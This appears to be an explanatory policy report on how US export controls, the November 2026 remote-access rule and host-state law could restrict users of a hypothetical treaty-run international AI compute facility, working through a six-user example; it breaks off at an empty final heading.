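# Can export controls and sanctions override the access rules of an international AI compute facility?

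## What would an international compute facility promise, and who could stop it?

An international compute facility would be a large data centre that several states run together under a treaty to provide computing power to users in many countries. Nobody has built one. The idea comes up in proposals for a global cap on AI computing, because universities, hospitals and companies would still need access to AI chips if their states agreed not to stockpile their own. The facility would promise a share of its computing power to every approved user, meaning any person or organisation it has accepted under its own access rules.

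Even if the facility approved a user, US export controls or the host state's law might still restrict that user's access. US controls could apply because the chips would almost certainly depend on US technology, and the host state's law could apply because the chips would be on its territory.

### Why a cap leads to shared chips

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute cap forbids training runs that exceed a set number of them. Miotti (2023) offered an early treaty template in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, but there is still no agreement on the number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four cap training at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range, and the other four leave the figure open.

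*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards. It also covers hardware, because inspectors can't count operations on chips they can't find. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its state has declared to the treaty's technical body. Big data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues don't consider very onerous because cloud customers already work that way.

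Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their theoretical speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, while 200 would reach 10^24 in about two months. So a university that wants a couple of hundred chips, which is a reasonable thing to want, could not keep them unmonitored on campus and would need space in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering access to AI infrastructure to persuade reluctant states to sign.

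Many people want shared computing for reasons unrelated to a cap. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries use AI, and the needs he named included affordable computing power (UN Geneva, 2026). The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) mentions sharing compute between countries as one form of cooperation. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public facilities with a mandate to serve developing countries, transparent eligibility criteria and independent review.

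A small parallel already exists. The AI Hub for Sustainable Development's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) announced 1.5 million hours of chip time for 130 African innovators, together with the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca. That equals about 170 chips running continuously for a year, or a little over one chip per innovator.

### What the proposals do about export controls

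None of the main proposals describes exactly this facility, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts international compute proposals in general at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. Export controls feature heavily in the closest proposals, mostly as a tool.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, Article VI bars any party from transferring AI chips without the technical body's authorisation. Transfers between parties carry a presumption of approval, and transfers to outsiders a presumption of denial. Outsiders could still rent chips remotely inside a member state, under monitoring, though according to the commentary parties could ban this too. These presumptions apply only to the technical body's approval. Article VI doesn't require parties to grant their own national export licences, so a Chinese buyer could have the body's approval and still need a US licence. This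 matters because the draft puts the United States and China jointly in charge, and China is under a US arms embargo.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) builds on today's export controls. Under its proposal, only countries that comply with an international agency's safeguards could import state-of-the-art chips, and that access would be the main reason to join. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists export controls among the ways to keep anyone from training above the compute limit.

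Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project, with a ban on frontier training outside it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) Half the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding states, and every founding government would have access to a kill switch. Countries that keep training frontier models on their own would lose all AI-related trade. According to the note, allies that make chips and chip-making machines could also threaten to withhold them from the US unless it agrees to share control.

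*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is probably the proposal with the most to lose from US controls. (This is Adrien Abecassis; the draft treaty's co-author is David.) The *Blueprint* calls for mid-sized powers to pool their computing to avoid depending on the United States or China, and it proposes no cap. The plan relies on European machines such as Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, and on five planned "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each. Its selling point is sovereignty, yet it assumes continued access to hardware sold largely by US companies, a large assumption that it acknowledges only in the endnotes. According to those notes, access to enough computing power means, in practice, access to US-produced chips, and ending this dependence would take parallel investment in semiconductors.

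In each case, a cap needs export controls, because without them states outside the treaty could buy the chips. A supplier state is therefore unlikely to abolish its controls just because a facility has opened, so the facility needs an exception for its users. The World Economic Forum (2026) does raise the problem for shared AI infrastructure, saying that partners should agree in advance which rules apply when laws conflict and what happens if a government invokes emergency powers.

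### Who controls the supply

The AI chip supply chain depends on very few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia, a US company, designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Japanese firms supply other essential equipment, and Forethought lists Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands among the countries essential to the chain. China has its own supply chain, which produces some notable AI chips, so a facility could in principle buy there.

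Any of these governments could hold up a delivery. The United States claims the most control over what happens after delivery, partly through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to foreign-made goods that rely on US technology. It also has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing, Abecassis and colleagues estimate, compared with 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the EU.

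The host state controls customs, the electricity supply, the police and the courts, and it can pass a law about who may use a computer on its soil. It may also come under pressure from allies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reported on a draft US letter warning 35 countries that had signed US-backed AI declarations not to join China's rival AI framework as well. It is unclear whether a treaty facility with Chinese members would count as such a framework, but a host that was one of those 35 countries would want to ask.

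### The vocabulary of export law

The US rules that matter most here are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and technology that also have military uses, such as the thermal cameras roofers use to find leaks. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Several key definitions date from a rule that brought the EAR's terms closer to those of the US arms-export regulations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016).

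- **Export.** A shop in Ohio posts the camera to a roofer in Dublin. If the parcel were going to Nairobi and only changed planes in Dublin, it would count as an export to Kenya, under the transit paragraph that CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US trade rules, reproduces.
- **Reexport.** The Dublin roofer sells the camera to a builder in Nairobi. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, this means sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another, in any manner.
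- **In-country transfer.** The roofer gives the camera to a cousin in Cork. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines this as "a change in end use or end user" within one foreign country. So a roofer who keeps the camera but starts using it to guard a warehouse has also made a transfer.
- **End user.** This is whoever finally receives and uses the item: the roofer, and not the courier who carried it.
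- **Licence.** BIS gives the Ohio shop permission to send this camera to this roofer for finding leaks. It may attach a licence condition, such as a ban on lending the camera out.

Most sales of most goods need no licence. Whether one does depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use.

These words are easier to apply to cameras than to computing time. If the facility's chips are in Europe and a researcher in Nairobi logs in, no chip has gone to Kenya, but it is unclear whether the end user is still the facility or is now the researcher. Part of this question is covered by a US rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

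### Three questions that people run together

"Does US law apply to the facility?" sounds like one question, but it contains three:

1. Does a state claim that its law applies?
2. Can that state enforce the law against the facility itself?
3. Can it enforce the law against those the facility depends on?

The United States can easily declare that its rules still apply to a chip installed in Europe, even if the Europeans disagree. Enforcing that claim against the facility is much harder, because US officials can't enter it and seize the machines, and the treaty might give it immunity from legal process. But the facility needs Nvidia for spare parts and software updates, a contractor to run the cooling, banks to move its money and engineers who may hold US passports. Many of these companies and people depend on business in the United States, and the facility's immunity would not obviously cover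 any of them.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a computing provider's position lets it both monitor users for a shared facility and enforce a state's export controls.

Something similar happened in June 2026, when Washington ordered Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company called the order disproportionate and disabled both models for all users worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns that standing controls of this kind could create two tiers of access. It recalls that when the US relaxed its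 old controls on encryption, the EU secured the benefit for its own members first and African states got what was left.

The parallel is imperfect because Anthropic runs its own models and can switch them off in an afternoon, whereas a chip that Nvidia has delivered generally keeps working without Nvidia's consent. Pressure through a chip supplier would probably take effect more slowly, as parts fail and software ages. The overreaction is more worrying for a facility, because a contractor with an order about one user may well decide it is safer to stop serving the whole facility.

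### An example facility and its six users

In this invented example, a treaty facility in an EU member state holds 20,000 Nvidia B200 chips. A B200 is roughly 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the facility has the power of about 45,000 H100s. That is more than half of the 79,000 H100-equivalents that Abecassis and colleagues counted in all the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025.

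The facility has approved six users, among many others, under its own access rules. Each logs in from its home country, and no chip leaves the building.

| Approved user | B200 chips | Why it is in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A Kenyan university | 400 | Its country is under no US arms embargo |
| A public health institute in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 50 | Harmless work, but in a country under a US arms embargo |
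| A Malaysian start-up | 200 | Its parent company is Chinese |
| A Chinese university | 150 | China is under a US arms embargo |
| A Russian state research institute | 50 | It belongs to a state under both US and EU sanctions |
| A company in a country under no embargo | 100 | The company itself is on the Entity List, the US list of named foreign bodies that need a licence to receive controlled items |

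Together they hold 950 chips, less than 5 percent of the facility. But under the draft by Scher and colleagues, even the smallest share, the Congolese institute's 50 B200s, is too big to keep at home. Those chips equal about 114 H100s, seven times the limit for an undeclared cluster, and on the same assumptions as before they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half months. If the institute loses its place in the facility, it can't lawfully run 50 chips in its own building instead.

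## Does US law follow chips that are installed abroad?

According to the US government, US law follows chips that are installed abroad. If TSMC fabricates a B200 in Taiwan and a treaty body buys it for a facility in Europe, the chip is under US export jurisdiction throughout, and would remain so if resold. As of December 2026, however, delivering the chip to most European hosts does not require a US licence.

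Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, an item is "subject to the EAR" if BIS has jurisdiction over it. People can confuse this with needing a licence, which other parts of the EAR determine. A facility could be full of chips that are subject to the EAR but need no licence today. BIS can add a licence requirement later without first extending its jurisdiction.

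### Three ways for a chip to come under the EAR

The simplest basis for applying US law to chips abroad is their US origin. Part 734 covers "all U.S. origin items wherever located", regardless of who owns them or how old they are. That would include a chip made at TSMC's plant in Arizona but generally not one made at its plants in Taiwan, so BIS needs another basis for jurisdiction over most of the facility's hardware.

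The second test is US content. A foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled US parts, or US software bundled with it, make up more than 25 percent of its value. For a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10 percent. If a Taiwanese company assembles a server with $60,000 of controlled US parts and sells it for $400,000, the US share is 15 percent, so this test would cover the server if it were shipped to Iran but not if it were shipped to Kenya. Some transactions have no minimum share, including those under the remote-access rule of November 2026.

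The third is the foreign direct product rule, which can cover a chip with no US parts. BIS has written about a dozen versions, each with its own list of products and its own list of places, users or uses. The relevant ones here are the advanced computing, supercomputer and Entity List versions.

Part 734 also lists items that are outside the EAR, but it has no exclusion for international organisations as such. The closest exclusion covers equipment that the US Defense Department sells, leases or lends to a foreign country or international organisation under its military sales programme, and that equipment comes under US arms-export law instead.

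### How powerful is a B200 in the eyes of BIS?

The advanced computing version applies to chips above a certain computing power, so the first step is to classify the chip under a numbered entry on the US control list. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. A B200 on its own would come under 3A090, and a server with eight of them under 4A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) split 3A090 into paragraph .a, for the most powerful chips, and paragraph .b, for a weaker tier. It also added ".z" paragraphs for equally powerful products whose main entry is elsewhere on the list, for example because they encrypt data.

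BIS measures power as total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The formula includes a 2 because a multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Manufacturers count the same way, so the speed on a data sheet already includes the doubling and only needs to be multiplied by the bit length. The formula uses the speed for ordinary ("dense") calculations. Nvidia often advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many zeros.

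- **H100.** Nvidia's specifications give about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second for the faster version. 989 × 16 = 15,824.
- **B200.** The equivalent figure is about 2,250 trillion. 2,250 × 16 = 36,000. With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, and the TPP comes out the same.

A data-centre chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H100 has 3.3 times that and the B200 7.5 times. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is also covered if its TPP is high enough for its area, which stops designers from avoiding the rule by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

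### Applying the advanced computing rule to a B200

The rule is in section 734.9(h) of the EAR, and it takes three steps to apply.

1. **Is the chip on the list of products?** Yes, because it falls under 3A090.
2. **Did US technology or US-derived equipment produce it?** There are two ways to meet this test, and a B200 probably meets both. The chip may be the "direct product" of listed technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR. Nvidia develops its chips largely in the United States, and the know-how for developing a 3A090 chip is on the list. Alternatively, the chip may come from a plant where a "major component" is the direct product of listed US technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, and TSMC relies on machines from US companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research.
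3. **Is it going to a covered destination?** Yes, because the rule covers "any location worldwide".

The third step would have gone differently two years ago, when a Taiwanese-made B200 on its way to a European treaty body would have been outside the advanced computing rule. In the November 2024 text of *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), that rule covered only chips going to certain groups of countries, or to any buyer that had its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent had its headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China). The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the advanced computing rule to the whole world. BIS has since scrapped most of the Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced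 IC Design* (2026).

The second step is the hardest for a facility to avoid because it doesn't depend on Nvidia being a US company. If a French company designed a chip as fast as the B200 and had TSMC make it, the plant test would bring that chip under the EAR too.

### The supercomputer and Entity List versions

The other two versions cover a wider range of products, with no minimum TPP, but apply in narrower circumstances. Both cover foreign-made items that are the direct product of listed electronics, computing or telecoms technology, or that come from plants that depend on it, so an ordinary memory chip could qualify.

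| Version | What brings the item under the EAR | Effect on the example facility |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | The item is a listed chip or computer, going anywhere in the world | Covers all 20,000 B200s |
| Supercomputer | Someone knows that the item will help to build, run, maintain or repair a supercomputer in China or Macau | None while the chips are in Europe |
| Entity List, footnotes 1 and 4 | Someone knows that a company with that footnote is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into equipment it makes or buys | Depends on the listed user's footnote |
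| Entity List, footnote 5 | The item is chip-making equipment for a company with that footnote, or for certain advanced chip plants in D:5 countries or Macau | None, since the facility doesn't make chips |

The supercomputer version would matter a great deal if the facility were in China. The EAR define a supercomputer, roughly, as a system in a limited space that can perform 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) with 64-bit numbers. About 2,700 B200s would reach that threshold. Once the facility reached it, even modest foreign-made electronics for repairs could be subject to the EAR.

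An ordinary Entity List entry affects only items already subject to the EAR, while an entry with a footnote brings more foreign-made items under the EAR. For the listed company in the example, a footnote would make little difference to the B200s, which are subject to the EAR anyway. It might matter for cheaper equipment, such as foreign-made network chips that the facility bought specially for that company.

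In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the footnote restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies. It then suspended the change until 9 November 2026, unless it extends the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If the suspension ends, the facility will have to check its users' owners as well as the users themselves.

### Why selling and installing a chip changes nothing

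US export jurisdiction depends on where an item came from or how it was made, so a sale doesn't end it. The EAR continue to apply to later reexports and in-country transfers, and the definitions of those two terms don't mention ownership. If the facility replaced its B200s in 2031 and sold the old ones to a university across town, the sale would be an in-country transfer of items subject to the EAR, even if no American were involved.

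These definitions do not, however, cover a facility that keeps running its chips for the same user and the same purpose, because that is neither a reexport nor a transfer. BIS seems to accept this in practice, up to a point. In guidance on 31 May 2026, it told bona fide data-centre operators that they need not stop using or servicing chips they already had, but only "until further notice". The rule of November 2026 goes further on changes of use. If a data centre starts supplying large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in D:5 countries, its owner or operator may need a licence, even if that owner or operator had no part in the original export.

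BIS can also restrict the use of installed hardware through software. Under section 734.19, a software key that lets someone use a piece of hardware, or renews a licence to use it, needs the same authorisation as the hardware. Suppose the facility legally buys its chips without an export licence and renews some of the software every year. If BIS later put the facility on the Entity List, the next renewal would need an export licence, but software that didn't need a key would keep working.

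BIS can also inform an individual supplier, by specific notice, that certain foreign-made items are subject to the EAR and that it needs a licence for them. An official can give this notice orally, as long as written notice follows within two working days. In principle, such a notice to Nvidia could delay the facility's next delivery.

Under Part 734, complying with foreign law does not excuse anyone from complying with the EAR, and complying with the EAR does not excuse anyone from complying with foreign law. BIS may check after delivery that an item is where it should be, but its officials must respect the host state's laws as far as possible and act consistently with international agreements that the United States has joined. A treaty with the United States as a party could therefore affect how BIS inspects the facility, but this alone would not remove the chips from US jurisdiction.

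### When does delivery need a licence?

The answer has changed several times since 2023. In that year BIS required licences for advanced chips going to countries in groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5, with exceptions for some close partners. From 17 November 2023 it also required a licence if the buyer was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips were going.

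The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have replaced this with a worldwide licence requirement and tiers of access. The rule was meant to reserve the largest clusters for countries and companies that accepted security measures, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

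For eighteen months, the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the published regulations although BIS did not enforce most of it, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. They asked whether they still needed a licence to sell to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. They had reason to ask, because the rule had moved the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips into the section that BIS wasn't enforcing. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the confusion.

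Under *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 31 May 2026, an exporter needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the buyer itself is located elsewhere. BIS presented this as a clarification, on the grounds that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule.

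The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. It restored the licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added five countries where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, don't need a licence for chips going to these five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

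One part of the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS removed could have applied directly to the facility's users. It extended the EAR to the weights of some AI models (the learned numbers that make a model work) if they were produced on controlled chips anywhere in the world. A model that an approved user trained on the facility's B200s might then have become a US-controlled item. But the control covered only unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. That is a hundred times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so no user could have lawfully trained such a model under the treaty.

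### Choosing a host and a headquarters

The rules on destinations and headquarters give these results for a delivery of B200s in December 2026. The results do not account for the separate rule on remote access, which can require a licence in any country.

| Where the chips go | Treaty body with its headquarters in Germany | Treaty body with its headquarters in China | US company |
|---|---|---|---|
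| Germany | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| Kenya | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| Singapore | Licence | Licence | No licence, with reporting |
| United Arab Emirates (D:4) | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| China (D:5) | Licence | Licence | Licence |

Singapore and Malaysia would otherwise be attractive hosts. They have many data centres and may be acceptable to governments that would object to a site in the United States or China. But a treaty body in Malaysia would need a licence for the same chips that a US cloud company could import there without one. The treaty body could perhaps rent from the cloud company, but the company would own the machines and could switch them off. Renting therefore seems a poor way to guarantee access, and it might not work at all if BIS decided that the treaty body was the real end user.

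A licence requirement still allows exports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves. Early in 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to send certain chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers only the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The H200 has roughly the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, and less than half that of a B200. A facility in China would therefore have some chance of getting a licence for H200s, but a smaller chance for B200s.

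The headquarters country is easier to overlook than the host country, since a treaty body's secretariat may be in a different country from its computers. Suppose the members compromised by putting the secretariat in Shanghai and the chips in Germany. Every delivery to Germany would then need a US licence. Using a German subsidiary probably wouldn't avoid this, because the requirement also depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

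The wording of the guidance fits companies better than treaty bodies. An international organisation has member states and no "ultimate parent company", so Chinese membership, or even a joint Chinese and American chair, should not trigger the headquarters rule if the seat is in Geneva. The answer is less certain if the members set the facility up as a company with shares and a Chinese state body holds most of them. The safest arrangement is for a treaty organisation with its seat outside the D:5 group to buy and own the chips directly. This requires very little drafting, though China may consider it significant.

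A host country that can import chips easily now might face tighter US rules later. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the US export control system, or Entity List designations for the people involved. A large facility will need spare parts almost immediately and new chips within several years, and each delivery must comply with the rules in force at the time. For example, a facility that opened in Singapore in October 2026 could have received its first chips without a destination-based licence but needed one for replacements a month later. A long-standing US ally is probably the host least likely to face new restrictions, although no country is guaranteed to avoid them.

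### Would it help to buy chips elsewhere?

Using advanced Chinese AI chips, the obvious alternative, could also violate US export controls. BIS warned of this risk on 13 May 2025, the day it announced it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and its warning included specific Huawei Ascend models. Penalties include prison, fines and the loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

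Using a Chinese company's chip in Kenya, for example, could violate US law. Huawei has a footnote 1 designation on the Entity List, so a foreign-made chip that it orders is subject to the EAR if the plant that makes it depends on listed US technology. Making such a chip for Huawei without a licence violates the EAR, which also forbid anyone to buy or use an item knowing that a violation has occurred. BIS suspects that most advanced Chinese chips were made in violation of these rules. A buyer would have a good defence if the chip came from a plant with no US-derived equipment, but would struggle to prove this.

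BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule doesn't list the Ascend warning among the things the rule withdraws. Withdrawing the warning would make little difference, because it only interprets other rules, and the footnote 1 test was still in Part 734 in April 2026. For a facility that also owns Nvidia chips, the most worrying penalty is the loss of export privileges, because a few hundred Ascends could endanger the supply of parts for 20,000 B200s.

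Refusing Chinese chips also carries a legal risk. A week after the US warning, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who helped implement it might be violating China's law against foreign sanctions. The United States could threaten a facility with Chinese members or staff for using Ascend chips, and China could threaten it if it refused them because of the US warning.

China also has extraterritorial rules. Its regulations on dual-use goods, in force since December 2024, allow the commerce ministry to control some foreign-made products that contain Chinese materials or depend on Chinese technology. In October 2025 the ministry applied this approach to rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other industries need. The new rules covered certain foreign-made magnets and materials if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, with case-by-case review where the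 end use was making advanced chips. China suspended these rules in November 2025 as part of the truce in which the United States suspended its ownership rule. The Chinese suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, a day after the American one, so the rules are in force again unless it was extended. They would affect the facility mainly through its suppliers, whose plants need the materials.

The other supplier states wouldn't give the facility a way around US controls either. Taiwan has its own permit system for strategic goods, and in 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted companies. Exporting a B200 from Taiwan has to comply with Taiwanese law as well as the EAR. Japan and the Netherlands have focused on chip-making equipment. Japan added advanced lithography and other chip-making equipment to its control list for all regions in July 2023, and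 the Netherlands did the same for advanced lithography equipment in September 2024. These controls don't stop a facility from buying finished chips, but they make it harder for China to produce an alternative.

Under Part 734, BIS normally applies the EAR to one type of lithography machine however small its US content, but it makes an exception if the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own control list. So in at least one narrow case, the United States has given up a claim because it trusted an ally to control the same item. Whether it would trust an international body in the same way is much less certain.

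The remaining option is to use weaker chips. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 falls outside 3A090, so the advanced computing rule normally won't cover it if it is made abroad. But the facility would need about 450,000 of these chips to match the raw computing power of 20,000 B200s. They would also use more electricity and lose more time passing data to one another. Weaker chips might suit a small facility whose users run modest models, but a facility that relied on them would be unlikely to persuade a state to give up its own chips.

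## Can US law block a user who only logs in from afar?

US law can block such a user, though indirectly. US export rules don't forbid a researcher in Shanghai or Kinshasa to log in to a computer in Europe. But since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a lot of computing power to customers from countries under a US arms embargo. If suppliers can't get that licence, the facility may have to choose between serving those users and receiving the chips.

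"A lot" means more than 12 million TPP (the measure of chip power from the previous section), or 333 B200s. The example facility has 20,000. Whether its users would put it over the threshold depends on how BIS counts them, which BIS has left surprisingly open.

### The old position: renting a computer is not an export

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed the opinion in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The reasoning is that someone who rents time on a server gets the results of a calculation but never receives the chip.

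BIS treated hosted software similarly. A company could let foreigners use a program on its US server without exporting anything, as long as they couldn't download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. If the facility lets users download controlled software along with their results, the download can still be an export even when the computing is not.

The opinions left a large gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company that could not lawfully import a B200 could rent one in a third country, and Wiley states plainly that US export controls did not bar data centres from offering such rentals.

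### ByteDance's chips in Norway

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used the gap on a large scale. It rented 2,304 B200s in Norway from Nscale, a British cloud company, according to a *Financial Times* report that Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, summarised. The chips are in Nscale's data centre at Glomfjord, as Seglsten (2026), in *Tiktok-eier utnytter smutthull ved Nscales datasenter i Norge*, noted. (The title means "TikTok owner exploits loophole at Nscale's data centre in Norway".)

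Nscale's customer on paper was Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, which brought in 73 percent of Nscale's 2025 revenue. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) found that Nscale's filings for its US stock market listing didn't mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document only labelled Spring a significant customer. Anyone who checked the customer's name and address would have seen a company in Singapore.

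This is probably the closest real case to the facility. The chips are the same model, they are in a friendly European country, a non-Chinese operator runs them, and the Chinese customer only logs in. The main difference is scale, since ByteDance alone had five times as many chips as the example's four users with links to embargoed countries combined.

### How the November rule works

BIS issued the new control as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but BIS can still revise it after public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" because a recent executive order changed the government's vocabulary.

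The rule adds a section 744.24 to the EAR. It doesn't redefine logging in as an export, and Wiley concludes that it narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. BIS instead made it an end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on what an item is for. A supplier needs a licence if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. **Is the item covered?** The list includes advanced chips, the computers and boards that contain them, and associated software and technology. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately. B200s are on it.
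2. **Will the item be used in a data centre that serves the customers BIS is worried about?** These are customers with their headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo), or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. The data centre can be anywhere in the world.
3. **Will those customers get more than 12 million TPP?** Direct and indirect access both count.
4. **Does the supplier know this?**

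The second question is about the data centre as a whole. Read literally, it means that once the facility is over the threshold, Nvidia needs a licence for every chip it sends there, including the 400 that will serve only the Kenyan university. A Kenyan researcher could therefore have to wait for hardware because of a user in Shanghai.

The EAR defines "knowledge" broadly enough to include awareness of a high probability, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. In the rule's preamble, BIS tells data centres, foreign chip plants and exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from D:5 countries or Macau. Pleading ignorance would be especially hard in the case of a treaty facility, because if the treaty promises China a share of the computing, Nvidia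 can read that promise before it ships any chips.

#### Could the facility split itself up?

BIS applies the 12 million TPP threshold to "linked data centers" as well as to single sites, so dividing the chips among several smaller sites does not necessarily avoid it. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose one site in Germany and another in Finland each give Chinese users access to 200 B200s, or 7.2 million TPP. If one scheduler sends jobs to whichever site is free, the sites probably count as linked, and their total is 14.4 million TPP.

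The facility could run a separate site for D:5 users with its own staff, storage and job queue. The licence requirement should then apply only to that site. This seems legally sound but politically awkward, because the treaty would promise equal access while the facility served Chinese and Congolese users from a separate site. It would also expose those users to any interruption in supply.

#### What if the Chinese users come later?

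A facility also can't avoid the rule by opening without D:5 users and approving them later, because the change of use can require a licence. Admitting one more user could therefore be regulated under US law, even if no hardware has moved for years.

Buying servers with little US content wouldn't free the facility from the control, because a US-origin chip stays controlled after a foreign company builds it into a foreign server. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision. A B200 is covered even if it is made in Taiwan.

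#### The ninety-day term

Data centres that already provided this much computing to D:5 customers before the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence to continue. Counted from 19 November, that period ends on 17 February 2027. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". The threat is unusually vague for a regulation, but it probably reflects the easiest way for BIS to act against an operator in Norway or Malaysia, which is to stop the next shipment.

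A new facility would have no existing services to protect. The deadline matters more if the treaty takes over a working supercomputing centre, as some proposals would, because the centre may keep its existing users. If those include large Chinese customers, the centre can no longer rely much on the May 2026 guidance that let operators keep using their chips.

#### The exception for recommender systems

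The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these don't pose the same threat to national security.

The exception could produce odd results for the facility. It could cover a Chinese shopping site that uses AI to sell more shoes but exclude a Congolese institute that uses AI to predict malaria outbreaks. It may also be hard to enforce, because a B200 used to rank videos can be switched to training a language model the same day. ByteDance, which runs one of the world's largest recommender systems, has an obvious reason to argue that its leased chips qualify.

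#### Would BIS grant a licence?

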